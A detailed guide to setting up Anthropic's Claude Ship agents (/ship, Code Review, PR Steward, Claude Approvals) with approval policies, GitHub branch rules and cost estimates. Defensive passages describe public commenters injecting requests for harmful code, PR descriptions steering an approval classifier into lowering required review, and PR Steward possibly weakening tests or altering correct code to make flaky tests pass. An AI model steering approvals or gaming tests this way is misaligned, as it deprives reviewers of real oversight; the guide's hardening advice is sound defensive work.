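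In a public repository, `/ship` does not commit anything for the developer, who has to commit pending changes by hand before a new pull request can go ahead. If the pull request already exists, `/ship` works on it without those changes, so the developer could mistakenly think it includes an edit that is still only on their machine. Read strictly, the rule also covers Claude's own fixes, so it is worth checking that those have reached GitHub.

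### Whose comments it reads

By default, `/ship` reads comments only from the developer, people with write access to the repository, and the Claude GitHub App, the account that posts Code Review's findings. This limit helps protect public repositories, where anyone could post a comment asking Claude to add harmful code.

`/ship` also ignores helpful comments from people who can read the repository but not change it, such as a designer or a lawyer. The developer can repeat the request in their own comment.

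Other bots need a plus sign and their name, as in the table above. Claude checks a comment from one of these bots against the code, which should prevent some pointless changes when a scanner raises a false alarm. A tool that reports problems through a failing check may not need adding, because `/ship` already works on failing checks.

### What decides whether the change can merge

Whether the pull request can merge depends on the developer's permissions and the repository's branch rules, according to Pogorelec. If the default branch requires a colleague's approval, `/ship` does not remove that requirement. Without such a rule, a developer with permission to merge can merge code that no other person has read.

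Some teams use a GitHub setting that cancels approvals after a new push. In those repositories, if `/ship` pushes a fix after the pull request is approved, the reviewer has to approve it again. The developer can avoid this by running `/ship stop` after the checks have passed and before asking for the final approval.

### From `git status` to a merged change

Suppose the online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its software charges for delivery when the total is exactly $50. A developer corrects this in the shop's private repository and runs `git status`. Shortened, the result is:

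```
On branch main
Changes not staged for commit:
  modified:   CLAUDE.md
  modified:   shop/delivery.py
  modified:   tests/test_delivery.py
Untracked files:
  october-orders.csv
```

Only the delivery code and its test belong to the fix. The spreadsheet contains real customers' orders, which the developer used to find the bug. Its name doesn't look like a secret, so `/ship` would probably commit it. `CLAUDE.md` has a new note on how to run the delivery tests, and `/ship` will not commit that. The developer deals with both files first:

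```
mv october-orders.csv ~/
git switch -c free-delivery
git add CLAUDE.md
git commit -m "Explain how to run the delivery tests"
```

The second command creates a branch, which keeps the note off the developer's copy of `main` until the team has reviewed it. Another `git status` now lists only the two files for the fix. The developer types `/ship high` in Claude Code, reads the notice about the commit and lets it go ahead.

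Claude pushes the branch, opens the pull request and reviews the change. It finds that the code checks the total before discounts, so a $55 order with a $10 coupon still gets free delivery. Claude decides this is a bug and pushes a fix. The shop does this on purpose, but nobody had written the rule down. The developer tells Claude to undo the fix, then adds the rule to `CLAUDE.md` and commits it by hand.

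Next a test of the basket page fails because it still checks for a delivery charge at $50. Claude updates the test, and the developer reads the edit to make sure that the test now checks for free delivery and hasn't just become less strict. A colleague with write access asks for a clearer variable name, and Claude renames the variable. The colleague then approves the pull request, the required checks pass and the developer merges it. `/ship` then stops watching the pull request.

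### What a week of use can tell a team

Osmani suggests running `/code-review` a few times to learn what it catches and where it goes wrong, and saving the lessons in files the team can review. A developer might do this on five or ten pull requests in a week. For each finding and each fix, they need only note whether they agreed with Claude and, if not, why.

The reasons are likely to be more useful than the score. Some disagreements will come from rules the team has never written down, like the shop's rule on discounts. Adding these rules to `CLAUDE.md` should help Code Review later as well.

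The developer can also count the pushes on each pull request to estimate roughly how many reviews the team would pay for if Code Review ran after every push. Tests that fail at random are worth fixing before the team starts paying for PR Steward to work on them. If the developer finds they could have merged without anyone's approval, the team should decide whether to allow that before giving any agent more work.

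A week of one developer's work is a small sample, and that developer knows the code well enough to spot a bad fix. Code Review may also perform differently from the local command, since it uses several agents and follows `REVIEW.md`. The trial doesn't test Claude Approvals, because none of the three commands applies an approval policy.

If the findings were mostly right but the developer often had to undo the fixes, the team could ask its admin for Code Review alone. If the fixes were mostly right too, PR Steward is worth trying in one repository, preferably one with reliable tests where every merge needs a colleague's approval.

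## Connecting GitHub and turning on Code Review and PR Steward

If the developer's trial goes well, an administrator can connect GitHub and turn on the agents in one repository. Anthropic recommends adding one agent at a time, starting with Code Review.

The Code Review steps below mostly follow Anthropic's October 2026 instructions, in which the feature is still labeled a preview. By 16 November, Anthropic had split those instructions into separate guides, whose headings appear in its *Claude Code Documentation Map*. The newer setup guide adds organization-wide default settings, so some menus may differ from those described here. The PR Steward details date from the launch on 23 November.

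### Who has to take part

The setup requires an Owner or Primary Owner in Claude and someone who can install GitHub Apps in the company's GitHub organization, the shared account that owns its repositories. In a small company, this may be one person. Otherwise, it is easiest for the two administrators to do the setup together, because it starts in Claude's settings and continues on GitHub.

A developer who works in the chosen repository should join the two administrators, who may not know which tests fail at random or which folders contain generated code.

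### Installing the Claude GitHub App

A GitHub App is a program that works on GitHub under its own name, with permissions the customer grants. The agents use the Claude GitHub App to read code and post their results.

1. The Owner opens the admin settings on claude.ai and finds the Code Review section. In October it was on the Claude Code page. Since the launch there has also been a Claude Ship page.
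2. The Owner clicks "Setup", or "Configure" in Anthropic's August help page.
3. On GitHub, the administrator picks the organization, chooses which repositories the App can access and approves its permissions.
4. Back in Claude's settings, the Owner selects the repositories for Code Review.
5. For each repository, the Owner chooses a review level and when reviews run, then sets a monthly spending limit for the organization.
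6. A developer opens a small test pull request. With automatic reviews, a check named "Claude Code Review" should appear within a few minutes. With reviews on request, the developer first has to comment `@claude review`.

Steps 3 and 4 create two separate lists of repositories, and Code Review works only in those on both. The administrator can give a GitHub App access to all repositories or only to selected ones. Selecting them is better because "all" includes every repository the company creates later.

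### What the App can do

In June 2026, Anthropic listed read and write access to a repository's contents, issues and pull requests. The October instructions also include write access to checks. This table shows why each agent would need that access. The Code Review column is based on Anthropic's explanation, and the other two are based on the work those agents do.

| Access | Code Review | PR Steward | Claude Approvals |
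|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | To examine the change and the code around it | To find the cause of a problem | To read the approval policy |
| Write code | Not needed | To push fixes | Not needed |
| Write to pull requests | To post findings | To explain each push | To post comments and approving reviews |
| Write to checks | To report the result | Probably not needed | To show which approvals are missing |

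A company that wants only Code Review still has to give the App write access to its code, because several Claude features share the App. The administrator can limit the risk by selecting only a few repositories and by using branch protection to stop anyone, including Apps, from pushing directly to the default branch.

GitHub shows the permissions before installation, and the administrator should read them there because the list may have changed since June. A company that installed the App during the preview should also check the App's settings page on GitHub. When an App's developer requests new permissions, GitHub keeps the old ones in force until the customer accepts. An unaccepted request could explain why Code Review works but PR Steward cannot push.

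### Choosing the first repository

A good first repository has perhaps five to twenty pull requests a week. With fewer, the team will wait a long time to learn anything, and with many more, it may stop reading the findings. The repository should also have reliable tests, which PR Steward depends on, and a branch rule that requires a colleague's approval.

If the online shop has separate repositories for its marketing pages, storefront and payments, the storefront is the sensible place to start. The marketing pages rarely change and contain few bugs that matter. Payments would benefit most from extra review, but a bad fix there could cost customers money.

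A public repository is a poor first choice if most of its changes come from forks, because neither agent starts on those changes automatically. It also helps to avoid a repository that already runs the Claude Code GitHub Action, a separate tool that runs Claude in the team's own CI. The Action responds to `@claude` comments too, so one comment could start both products.

The newer setup guide has instructions for covering a whole GitHub organization at once. It's better to wait until the team has a few weeks of results before using that option.

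### Quick, Standard or Deep

Customers can choose one of these review levels for each repository, and the newer setup guide also covers setting a default for the organization.

Standard is a reasonable starting point because the team does not yet know what Code Review misses. Quick suits internal tools and documentation, where a missed bug is easy to fix later. Deep makes more sense for code that handles payments, logins or stored data. A team that is unsure could try Deep for two weeks and count how many Important findings it would have regretted missing.

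### When reviews run

The Owner sets the timing in a menu that the October instructions call "Review Behavior":

- **Once after PR creation:** Code Review runs when a developer opens a pull request or marks a draft as ready. Later pushes do not get a review unless someone asks.
- **After every push:** Code Review runs again whenever the code changes. It can catch a bug in a fix, and it closes the comment thread on a finding once the developer has fixed the problem.
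- **Manual:** Code Review runs only when someone comments `@claude review`.

`@claude review` works with all three settings and on drafts. The pull request must be open, and the command must come at the start of a general comment on the pull request, not a comment on a line of code. `@claude review always` is useful for a single important change in a repository set to Manual.

### What the labels mean

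| Label | Color in the diff | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | Red | A bug to fix before merging | Fix it, or explain to the reviewer why it is wrong |
| Nit | Yellow | A minor problem | Fix it if the fix is quick |
| Pre-existing | Gray | A bug that was there before the change | Usually fix it in a separate pull request |

In the shop's tax change, a wrong rounding rule would be Important and a confusing error message might be a Nit. Code Review's labels rate severity, not confidence, so an Important finding can still be wrong. Each finding's "Why this was flagged" section explains how Claude checked the problem and is worth opening before anyone rewrites code.

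Code Review does not answer replies to its findings, and replying does not dismiss a finding. To dismiss one without changing the code, the developer resolves its thread. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons send feedback that Anthropic uses to tune the product, and they do not affect the pull request.

A team that wants its own CI to act on the findings can read the counts from the last line of the check's details. Important findings are listed there as `normal`, so a script that searches for "important" would find nothing and let every change through.

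### Changing what Code Review flags

Code Review takes instructions from `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`. Most teams need both, for different purposes.

`CLAUDE.md` is for facts and rules that apply to all work on the project, such as "prices are in cents". If a change breaks one of these rules, Code Review reports a Nit. Code Review also reports changes that make a statement in `CLAUDE.md` out of date. A `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder applies only to files under that subfolder, so the payments folder can have stricter rules than the rest of the shop.

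`REVIEW.md` is for instructions about the review itself: what counts as Important, what to skip and how many minor findings to post. It belongs in the main folder of the repository. The shop's might look like this:

```markdown
# Review instructions

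## Severity
Use Important for wrong prices, tax or refunds, for exposed
customer data, and for anything that stops a checkout.
Naming and style are Nits at most.

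## Minor findings
Post at most three Nits. Put the number of others in the summary.
After the first review, post only Important findings.

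## Skip
- Everything in `generated/`
- Formatting, which CI already checks

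## Always check
- Price changes have a test that uses a discount code
- Error messages contain no names, addresses or card details
```

The severity rules matter most because Code Review uses them to identify which mistakes are serious for the team's business. A team that gets too many false alarms could add a rule requiring any claim about how the code behaves to cite a file and line.

The file can also direct Code Review to information outside the diff. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* includes a sample review of an insurer's claims page. One finding is that the page requests fresh data every time it redraws. The project's written plan requires the page to store the data, because the system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second. That limit can't be learned from the code alone, and Code Review found the problem because its instructions included checking the change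 against the plan.

Anthropic warns that a long `REVIEW.md` weakens the rules that matter most. It makes sense to start with about ten lines and add a rule only after a review makes a mistake the rule would have prevented. The course suggests adjusting the file monthly.

A few details of how Code Review reads the file have changed or depend on the repository:

- **Branch:** The newer guide has a section on which branch's copy applies, with separate cases for protected branches. The safest approach is to merge `REVIEW.md` into the default branch first and then test it on a new pull request.
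- **Other files:** Anthropic's August instructions said that Code Review would not load files mentioned in `REVIEW.md`. The newer guide has sections on including other files and on `REVIEW.md` files in subfolders. Rules written directly in the main file should work under both versions.
- **The local command:** `/code-review` ignored `REVIEW.md` when Osmani described it on 24 November. Version 2.1.333 of Claude Code, released on 30 November, makes it follow the copy on the default branch, according to Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026). An AI agent helps write that site, so it is worth checking the release notes. If the report is right, developers with the update can test the team's rules before they push.

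Anyone who can change `REVIEW.md` can tell Code Review to skip a folder, so the team should require a senior developer's approval for changes to that file, for example through CODEOWNERS.

### Turning on PR Steward

Once the team trusts most of Code Review's findings, an Owner can add PR Steward. Waiting is better because PR Steward acts on those findings and could turn a false alarm that a developer would have ignored into an unnecessary commit.

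Anthropic advises using PR Steward in manual mode before letting it start automatically. In manual mode, it waits for a developer to comment `@claude steward`. The developer who asked for help will expect new commits and is more likely to read them.

PR Steward then works on failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments. After each push, the author should read its explanatory comment alongside the diff and look first at any changes to tests. For instance, if PR Steward changed an expected price in a test from $50 to $55, the author has to know which price is right.

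A developer can direct the work with a comment that starts with `@claude`:

| Comment | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| `@claude steward` | Starts PR Steward on this pull request |
| `@claude fix the refund test, but leave the tax code alone` | Narrows the work |
| `@claude keep both discount rules when you resolve the conflict` | Supplies a business decision |
| `@claude stop` | Makes PR Steward stop working on the pull request |

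Instructions like these are most useful for merge conflicts, because Git can show that two people changed the same line but not which change the business wanted. If both people are available, they may be able to resolve the conflict faster themselves.

PR Steward pushes to the developer's branch, so the copy on the developer's machine falls behind. The developer should run `git pull` before editing again. Otherwise, GitHub will reject the next push, and force-pushing to get around the rejection could erase PR Steward's fixes.

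Anthropic's product page quotes two customers. Alex Devkar, a senior vice president at the car retailer Carvana, says PR Steward is helping teams in a pilot spend less time on review feedback. Vatsal Bhatt, a director of engineering at the telecoms company TELUS, wants all three agents to start automatically but keeps a human involved. Anthropic selected these quotes, and they include no figures, so a team's own record of which fixes it kept or undid is better evidence.

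### Settings for busy and quiet repositories

| Setting | Busy repository | Quiet repository |
|---|---|---|
| Review level | Quick or Standard, because the cost and the number of comments add up | Standard, or Deep if mistakes would be expensive |
| Timing of reviews | Once per pull request, or Manual if many changes are trivial | After every push, because there are few pushes to pay for |
| PR Steward | Automatic after a successful trial, because conflicts and failed checks are frequent | Manual, because developers can easily ask when they need it |

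If a repository gets 40 pull requests a week, each with three more pushes after it opens, reviewing every push would produce about 160 reviews, compared with 40 if Code Review runs once per pull request. Many of the extra reviews would cover small corrections.

With a single review, only a colleague checks the later commits, including those from PR Steward. On a busy repository, a good compromise is to review once automatically and have the author comment `@claude review` after a large fix. Manual reviews save more money, but developers may forget to request one for a change that needs it.

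A repository that rarely changes can still be risky. If the only person who understood an old billing program has left, Deep reviews after every push may be worth the cost, even if the program changes only twice a month. Automatic fixes are less attractive there because there may be nobody who can tell whether they are right.

### When no review appears

The "Claude Code Review" check on the pull request is the first place to look. If the check is there, it usually shows the cause, such as a failed run or a review skipped because of the budget.

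| What the team sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No check on any pull request | The repository is missing from one of the two lists | Check the App's access on GitHub, then Claude's settings |
| No check on one pull request | It is a draft or comes from a fork, or reviews are Manual | Comment `@claude review` |
| The comment has no effect | It is on a line of code, the command is not at the start, or its author lacks write access | Have someone with write access post it as a general comment |
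| A comment about the budget | The organization has reached its spending limit or used up its credits | Follow the link in the comment to the admin page |
| A check titled "Code review failed" or "Code review timed out" | The run broke off | Comment `@claude review`, unless the check shows that a new run is already waiting |
| Findings in the check but none on the code | GitHub rejected the comments, often because the lines had moved | Open the check's details |

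If automatic reviews stop after someone adds an approval policy, the policy may lack the `advisory` line from Anthropic's example.

A missing second review may also be normal, because some pushes keep the earlier result. The newer documentation has a section on these cases. A failed review never blocks a merge, so someone could merge without noticing that Code Review found nothing only because it never finished.

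### Too many minor findings

The quickest way to reduce comments is to limit Nits in `REVIEW.md`, then list folders and topics to skip. If the same unwanted finding keeps returning, a specific rule against it should work better than a general request to be brief. Lowering the review level may also reduce comments, but it could hide serious bugs.

Before changing anything, the team should check which tool posted the comments. In October, *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews* (mergesort, 2026) parodied a review that filled several sections with advice about one changed string. The parody opens with a notice that Claude has finished the task and a link to the job, which looks like output from the Claude Code GitHub Action. A team that runs both the Action and Code Review could get two sets of comments. If it wants only Code Review, it should turn off the Action's automatic reviews in the repository's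 CI instructions.

### Unwanted commits

When PR Steward pushes an unwanted change, the developer should comment `@claude stop` before undoing it. Otherwise PR Steward may detect the same failing test again and push another fix. Its comment after the push explains how to undo the change, and `git revert` also works.

The next step is to find out what prompted the commit. If it was a mistaken finding, a line in `REVIEW.md` may prevent another. If it was a test that fails at random, someone has to fix the test, because PR Steward could keep changing correct code to make it pass. If it was an unwritten business rule, the rule belongs in `CLAUDE.md`.

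If the team undoes more than about one fix in five, it should return to manual mode, or turn off PR Steward in that repository and keep Code Review.

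## Writing the approval policy and enforcing it on GitHub

Claude Approvals should be the last agent a team adds, because it can let a change merge without a second person reading it. What it allows depends on the approval policy, which the team writes in `.claude/approvals.yml`, and on the GitHub branch rules that control merging, which an administrator sets. A strict policy has little effect if the GitHub rules don't enforce it. The details below date from 23 to 30 November 2026.

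### How Claude Approvals reaches a decision

Anthropic designed Claude Approvals to use the policy in the default branch, so a developer can't loosen the rules for a pull request by editing the policy within it. Claude Approvals applies the strictest matching rule, counts the approvals so far, and posts the result as a check named "Claude Approvals" and a comment. If every matching rule lets Claude approve, it can also post an approving review as `claude[bot]`.

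The approving review can help a change merge, because GitHub may count it toward the required approvals. The check can block the merge, but only after an administrator has made it a required check.

### The fields in a policy file

A policy is a list of rules in YAML, a text format for settings. Most of the fields below appear in Anthropic's example policy. Daine Mawer (2026) lists the values of `claude` and the two kinds of condition in the blog post *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?*

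| Field | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the file format, currently `1` |
| `mode` | `observe` to report decisions only, `enforce` to apply them |
| `purpose` | The reason for the rule, in plain words |
| `paths` | The files the rule covers; `"**"` covers every file |
| `verdict` | The rule's result, made up of `claude` and `seats` |
| `claude` | Whether Claude `approves`, `comments` or `blocks` |
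| `seats` | How many people the change needs |
| `advisory` | With `claude/code_review`, keeps automatic Code Reviews running |
| `if`, `override` | Conditions based on facts about the change or a classifier's answer |

If a team leaves out `mode`, the policy defaults to `enforce` rather than the more cautious `observe`, according to ryanvale (2026) in the Chinese-language post *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* ("observe mode does not mean zero side effects"). Writing `mode: observe` explicitly is safer.

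The other is `seats`. If someone with write access opens the pull request, that person fills a seat without approving anything. So `seats: 2` requires the author and one colleague, and `seats: 1` means nobody else has to review it. GitHub never accepts an author's approval of their own pull request, so one required approval there is closer to `seats: 2` than to `seats: 1`.

### A policy for the online shop

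Suppose the online shop keeps its help pages in `docs/`, its program in `shop/` and its billing code in `shop/billing/`. It wants Claude to approve changes to help pages, one colleague to approve ordinary code and two colleagues to approve billing code.

```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Help pages need only their author. Claude may approve."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
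    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "Code and rule files need the author and one colleague."
    paths:
      - "shop/**"
      - "tests/**"
      - "requirements.txt"
      - "CLAUDE.md"
      - "**/CLAUDE.md"
      - ".mcp.json"
      - ".claude/**"
      - ".github/**"
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

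  - purpose: "Billing needs the author and two colleagues."
    paths: ["shop/billing/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 3 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The rule for code also covers other files that can do as much damage. `requirements.txt` lists the outside software the shop depends on, and `.mcp.json` connects agents to other tools. Without the entry `**/CLAUDE.md`, the rule for help pages would let Claude approve a `CLAUDE.md` added to `docs/`, which could give agents new instructions.

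Requiring two people for `"**"` and adding a looser rule for the help pages wouldn't work on its own, because the help pages would match both rules and Claude Approvals would apply the stricter one. Listing folders avoids this problem, but a new top-level folder matches no rule until someone adds it. The shop should open a test pull request in such a folder to see how Claude Approvals treats it, and should have GitHub require a colleague's approval there either way.

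### Three pull requests under this policy

Assume for now that the shop has switched to `enforce` and that all three authors have write access.

| Change | Rules that apply | People needed | Can Claude approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typo in `docs/returns.md` | Help pages | The author | Yes |
| A new delivery charge in `shop/delivery.py`, with an update to `docs/delivery.md` | Help pages and code | The author and one colleague | No |
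| New tax rounding in `shop/billing/tax.py` | Code and billing | The author and two colleagues | No |

The typo fix needs no one besides its author, who fills the only seat. Claude posts an approving review, and the change can merge once the shop's tests pass.

The delivery change also touches a help page. The stricter rule applies to the whole pull request, so Claude doesn't approve any of it, and the check's title should be "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". The check passes after a colleague approves. A developer who wants the help page to go live sooner can put it in its own pull request.

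The tax change starts with one of its three seats filled. If GitHub's own rule requires only one approval, the first colleague's approval satisfies it. After that, only the Claude Approvals check can block the merge, and only if the shop has made it a required check. Otherwise, the author can merge without the second colleague's approval.

If a bot had opened the tax change, it would presumably have started with no seats filled and needed three people. A team whose agents open many pull requests may find that too slow. `/ship` has the opposite problem. It opens pull requests under the developer's name, so the developer fills a seat even if Claude wrote the code and the developer has barely read it.

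### Conditions and classifiers

A condition makes a rule depend on more than file location. It can use facts about the pull request, such as `pr/diff_lines` for the number of changed lines, `pr/authors` for who wrote it and `pr/base` for the branch it targets. It can also use a model's judgment, such as `claude/code_review = pass`.

A team can write its own classifiers and keep them in `.claude/classifiers/`. The shop might ask, "Could this change alter the price a customer pays?" and require another colleague's approval if the answer is yes. That would catch a price calculation in a folder nobody had listed under billing.

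A classifier can be misled because the pull request's author supplies the text it reads. Mawer quotes Anthropic's warning that this text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so reduce the approval a change needs. For example, a description might call a new discount formula a routine cleanup with no effect on prices. The author may honestly believe this, and the model may classify the change accordingly. For important folders, Anthropic recommends requiring a person's approval through a rule that does not use a classifier, as the shop's billing rule does.

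The number of changed lines is harder to dispute, but it is a poor measure of risk because a one-line edit can change every price in the shop. A size limit works best as an extra restriction on changes that are already fairly safe. For example, the policy could let Claude approve edits to help pages only if they are short.

### Keeping automatic Code Reviews

Adding a policy can stop automatic Code Reviews, even in observe mode. According to ryanvale, this normally happens when the policy covers every file in a pull request and no matching rule names `claude/code_review`. A policy that covers `"**"` without such a rule could stop automatic reviews across the whole repository.

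If the policy covers only some folders, its effect can look random. A change to `shop/delivery.py` alone might get no review, while the same change gets one if it also includes a file outside the policy. This is why each of the shop's three rules has its own `advisory` line. A single line in the file may not apply everywhere.

The line's position also affects when reviews run. If the line is under `advisory` and has no review level of its own, the repository's existing review timing still applies. In an `if` condition, it may start a paid review when the pull request opens and after every push, so a team that reviews each pull request only once should check the timing again after adding the condition.

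The simplest test is to open a small pull request in each folder and look for the "Claude Code Review" check. Writing down the current review settings before merging the policy helps the team tell what has changed.

### Who can turn it on or off

Anyone who can merge a policy file can turn on Claude Approvals, so the team should decide in advance who may change the policy. If an Owner turns the agent off for the whole organization, it stays off even if someone merges another policy file.

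Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to policy files and classifiers, but ryanvale notes that in observe mode this can be the author of the change. A GitHub rule that requires a colleague to approve changes to `.claude/` is stronger.

To stop the agent, the Owner should use Anthropic's procedure for turning it off. Deleting the policy file or returning to `observe` does not reliably stop it, and classifiers can keep running, and costing money, in observe mode. If the check is required on GitHub, the administrator should remove that requirement before the Owner turns the agent off. Otherwise pull requests could wait indefinitely for a check that no longer arrives.

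### The rules to set on GitHub

Anthropic compares Claude Approvals to "a smarter CODEOWNERS file". The ordinary CODEOWNERS file is still worth keeping, because GitHub enforces it without relying on any agent. The shop's could look like this:

```
*            @online-shop/developers
/docs/
CLAUDE.md    @online-shop/developers
```

GitHub uses the last line that matches a file. The first line makes the developers' team the owner of every file. The second removes the owner from help pages, so Claude can approve changes to them, and the third restores the owner for any `CLAUDE.md`, including one inside `docs/`. When GitHub is set to require approval from owners, a team member other than the author must approve any change to a file the team owns.

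An administrator then sets these rules for the default branch, in the repository's settings under "Rules" or "Branches":

| GitHub setting | The shop's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | 1 | Claude's review may be enough for help pages |
| Require review from Code Owners | On | Every other change needs a colleague |
| Dismiss stale approvals after new commits | On | A colleague has to approve the code that will merge |
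| Required checks | The shop's tests and "Claude Approvals" | Neither check can replace the other |
| People who can bypass the rules | Two administrators, for emergencies | No agent or bot should have this permission |

Dismissing stale approvals is especially useful with PR Steward. Without it, PR Steward could push a fix after a colleague has approved a change, and the new code could merge under the old approval. As with `/ship`, it makes sense to ask for approval only after PR Steward has finished.

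The team in CODEOWNERS should contain only people. Charlie Labs, which sells an AI coding agent, recommends this in its documentation and adds that GitHub cannot tell a person from an agent using that person's account. If an agent has access to someone's account, no approval rule can prove that the person read the code.

GitHub may not always count Claude's approving review. Anthropic says the review can be the one approval a branch rule requires. But *Prepare repository rules*, the setup guide for an approval tool called Extra CODEOWNERS, says GitHub's public documentation does not guarantee this for reviews from third-party Apps. It recommends testing this in a disposable repository. If GitHub does not count the review, a colleague will just have to approve the typo fix.

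**The administrator should make each important test or build its own required check.** Claude Approvals doesn't consider CI results, so if it were the shop's only required check, someone could merge a tax change that breaks the checkout.

When adding the Claude Approvals check, the administrator can choose which App GitHub accepts it from. Choosing the Claude GitHub App prevents another program from posting a passing check with the same name. The requirement should apply only to the default branch, because pull requests into other branches usually do not get this check.

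### How a change can merge with no second person looking

Even with a policy in place, a pull request can merge when only its author has looked at it, or when nobody has. There is a setting to prevent each.

| Case | What happens | Setting that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The author fills the only seat | With `seats: 1`, the policy needs nobody else | `seats: 2`, with "Require review from Code Owners" on GitHub |
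| A bot's change needs no seats | With `seats: 0`, no person has to look at all | `seats: 1`, so that a person has to approve |
| GitHub counts Claude's review | Claude supplies the one approval the branch rule requires | "Require review from Code Owners", with only people as owners |
| Claude approves without a review | `claude: approves` does not start a Code Review | A condition that lets Claude approve only after Code Review passes |
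| GitHub merges automatically | Claude's approval can complete the requirements before anyone looks | Turn off "Allow auto-merge", or require a code owner's approval |

These cases can combine. Suppose a bot corrects prices in the help pages every night. With `seats: 0`, `claude: approves`, one required approval and auto-merge, a wrong price could reach customers without anyone seeing it. Changing `seats` to 1 would hold the pull request until a person approved it, as long as the Claude Approvals check is required.

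Auto-merge is the least dangerous of the five on its own because it waits for the same approvals and checks that a person merging by hand would need. Turning it off does not fix a weak rule, but it does give the author a chance to notice that nobody else has reviewed the change.

The shop's rule for help pages still allows one of these cases, because Claude can approve a page before Code Review has read it. The `advisory` line keeps the review running, but Claude's approval doesn't depend on the result. This does no harm in observe mode, where Claude approves nothing. Before switching to `enforce`, the shop should add the condition given under "Let Claude approve only when Code Review passes" in Anthropic's setup guide. A team that doesn't want to pay for those extra reviews could set the help pages to `claude: comments` and have a colleague approve them.

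### Moving from observe to enforce

In observe mode, the check's title starts with "(observe mode)" and the comment explains what the policy would have decided. The check usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as passing, so it normally blocks nothing even as a required check. ryanvale lists some exceptions:

- If a pull request changes the policy or a classifier, the check may wait for one person. If the edit makes the file invalid, the check fails.
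- If the policy on the default branch is unusable, the check fails until someone repairs it.
- If the title is "Withheld", the check isn't passing yet, and its summary gives the reason.

A team can move to `enforce` in this order:

1. Merge the policy with `mode: observe`, and leave the existing approval rules and CI checks as they are.
2. Compare the agent's decisions with what people did, for perhaps three weeks. The most useful pull requests are those Claude would have approved but a colleague sent back.
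3. Make the Claude Approvals check a required check while the policy is still in observe mode. Its name may not appear in GitHub's list until it has run in the repository.
4. Open a pull request that changes `observe` to `enforce`, and have a colleague approve it.
5. Repeat the typo, delivery and tax examples with small test changes. Check that the tax change really does wait for a second colleague.

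The order of the third and fourth steps matters. If the shop switches to `enforce` first, Claude can start approving help pages before the check can stop a billing change that lacks a colleague's approval.

A drop in waiting time after the switch doesn't by itself show that the policy works. The Claude Code team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person, according to Wang. The team also tracks how often it undoes a change and how many incidents it has. If those rates rise, the team has only moved the work from reviewing changes to repairing them. A small company may have too few incidents for a meaningful rate, but it can still check whether a stricter rule would have caught each one.

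### Mawer's criticism of the starter policy

Anthropic's setup guide offers starter policies that a team can copy. Mawer objects to the first, which lets almost any change merge with one seat and Claude's approval once Code Review passes. The author of the change can fill that seat, so a passing Code Review replaces review by a colleague.

Mawer tested this policy against a real repository and found that almost every change to an agent's instructions, a dependency or a CI workflow could merge without anyone but its author looking at it. Those files deserve particular care because a mistake in them can lead to others. A bad line in `CLAUDE.md` can affect everything agents write afterwards, and a changed CI workflow can remove the tests that would have caught the next bug.

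Claude Approvals protects some files regardless of the policy. Mawer's list of them includes policy files, classifiers, the main `REVIEW.md`, `CODEOWNERS` and a few files that control how Git behaves. It omits `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` (another file of instructions for agents), `.mcp.json` and `.github/`, and Anthropic tells teams not to rely on protection for unlisted files. The omission of `CLAUDE.md` and `.github/` is odd, since `/ship` refuses to commit changes to them.

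Mawer proposes letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. A model that wrongly flags a change as affecting logins takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time, but if it misclassifies a risky change as routine, the author may be the only person who reads it. Mawer would let AI approve changes only in narrow, low-risk paths, using rules based on facts, and would still have a person other than the author review code, dependencies, CI and agents' instructions.

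Much of this agrees with Anthropic's guidance. Anthropic warns that the author can fill a seat, that text can influence classifiers, and that important paths need a person regardless of a model's assessment. But the starter policy is looser than the accompanying warnings, and a team in a hurry is more likely to copy the policy than to read all the warnings.

Mawer's rule conflicts with how the Claude Code team works. Wang reports that a classifier there decides whether a change needs zero, one or two people, although changes to some paths always need one. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Even so, the share of changes the team had to undo fell while its output grew.

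That record suggests Mawer's rule may be too strict for some teams, but it doesn't justify a new customer starting with the permissive policy, because the Claude Code team has other safeguards, such as its separate security review. Mawer's test measured what the policy allows in one repository, but not how many of the allowed changes would have caused harm.

The shop's policy follows Mawer on everything except the planned Code Review condition for help pages, where Claude's judgment can replace a colleague's. A colleague still reads every code change, so Claude Approvals will save little time beyond the help pages. If the shop later wants to save more time, it could reasonably drop the second reader for test fixtures (the sample data that tests use). In Anthropic's own example, one person is enough for fixtures once Code Review passes, and a bad fixture is unlikely to reach a customer directly.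 The tests themselves should keep their second reader, since a billing bug can go unnoticed for months if a test is weakened.

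## Estimating, limiting and stopping the spending

An organization can roughly estimate its Claude Ship bill before turning anything on, because Anthropic has given an average cost per review. The costs of PR Steward's fixes and of the classifiers in an approval policy are harder to predict, and the best way to measure them is to run a pilot.

### A formula for the monthly bill

```
monthly cost = pull requests × reviews per pull request × cost per review
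             + PR Steward's work
             + classifiers
```

The first line will probably be the largest. When Anthropic released the preview of Code Review in March 2026, it said a review cost $15 to $25 on average. Its October instructions repeat that range but still describe the preview. The range is a single average for all reviews, and customers now choose between Quick, Standard and Deep, so it is best treated as a historical starting point.

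The number of reviews per pull request depends mostly on when the Owner has set reviews to run. If they run after every push, PR Steward's pushes also trigger a review.

The table below is an illustration for a company with 200 pull requests a month.

| Use of Code Review | Reviews a month | At $15 each | At $20 each | At $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, for 60 of the pull requests | 60 | $900 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
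| Once per pull request | 200 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Once each, and a second review for 50 of them | 250 | $3,750 | $5,000 | $6,250 |
| Four times per pull request | 800 | $12,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |

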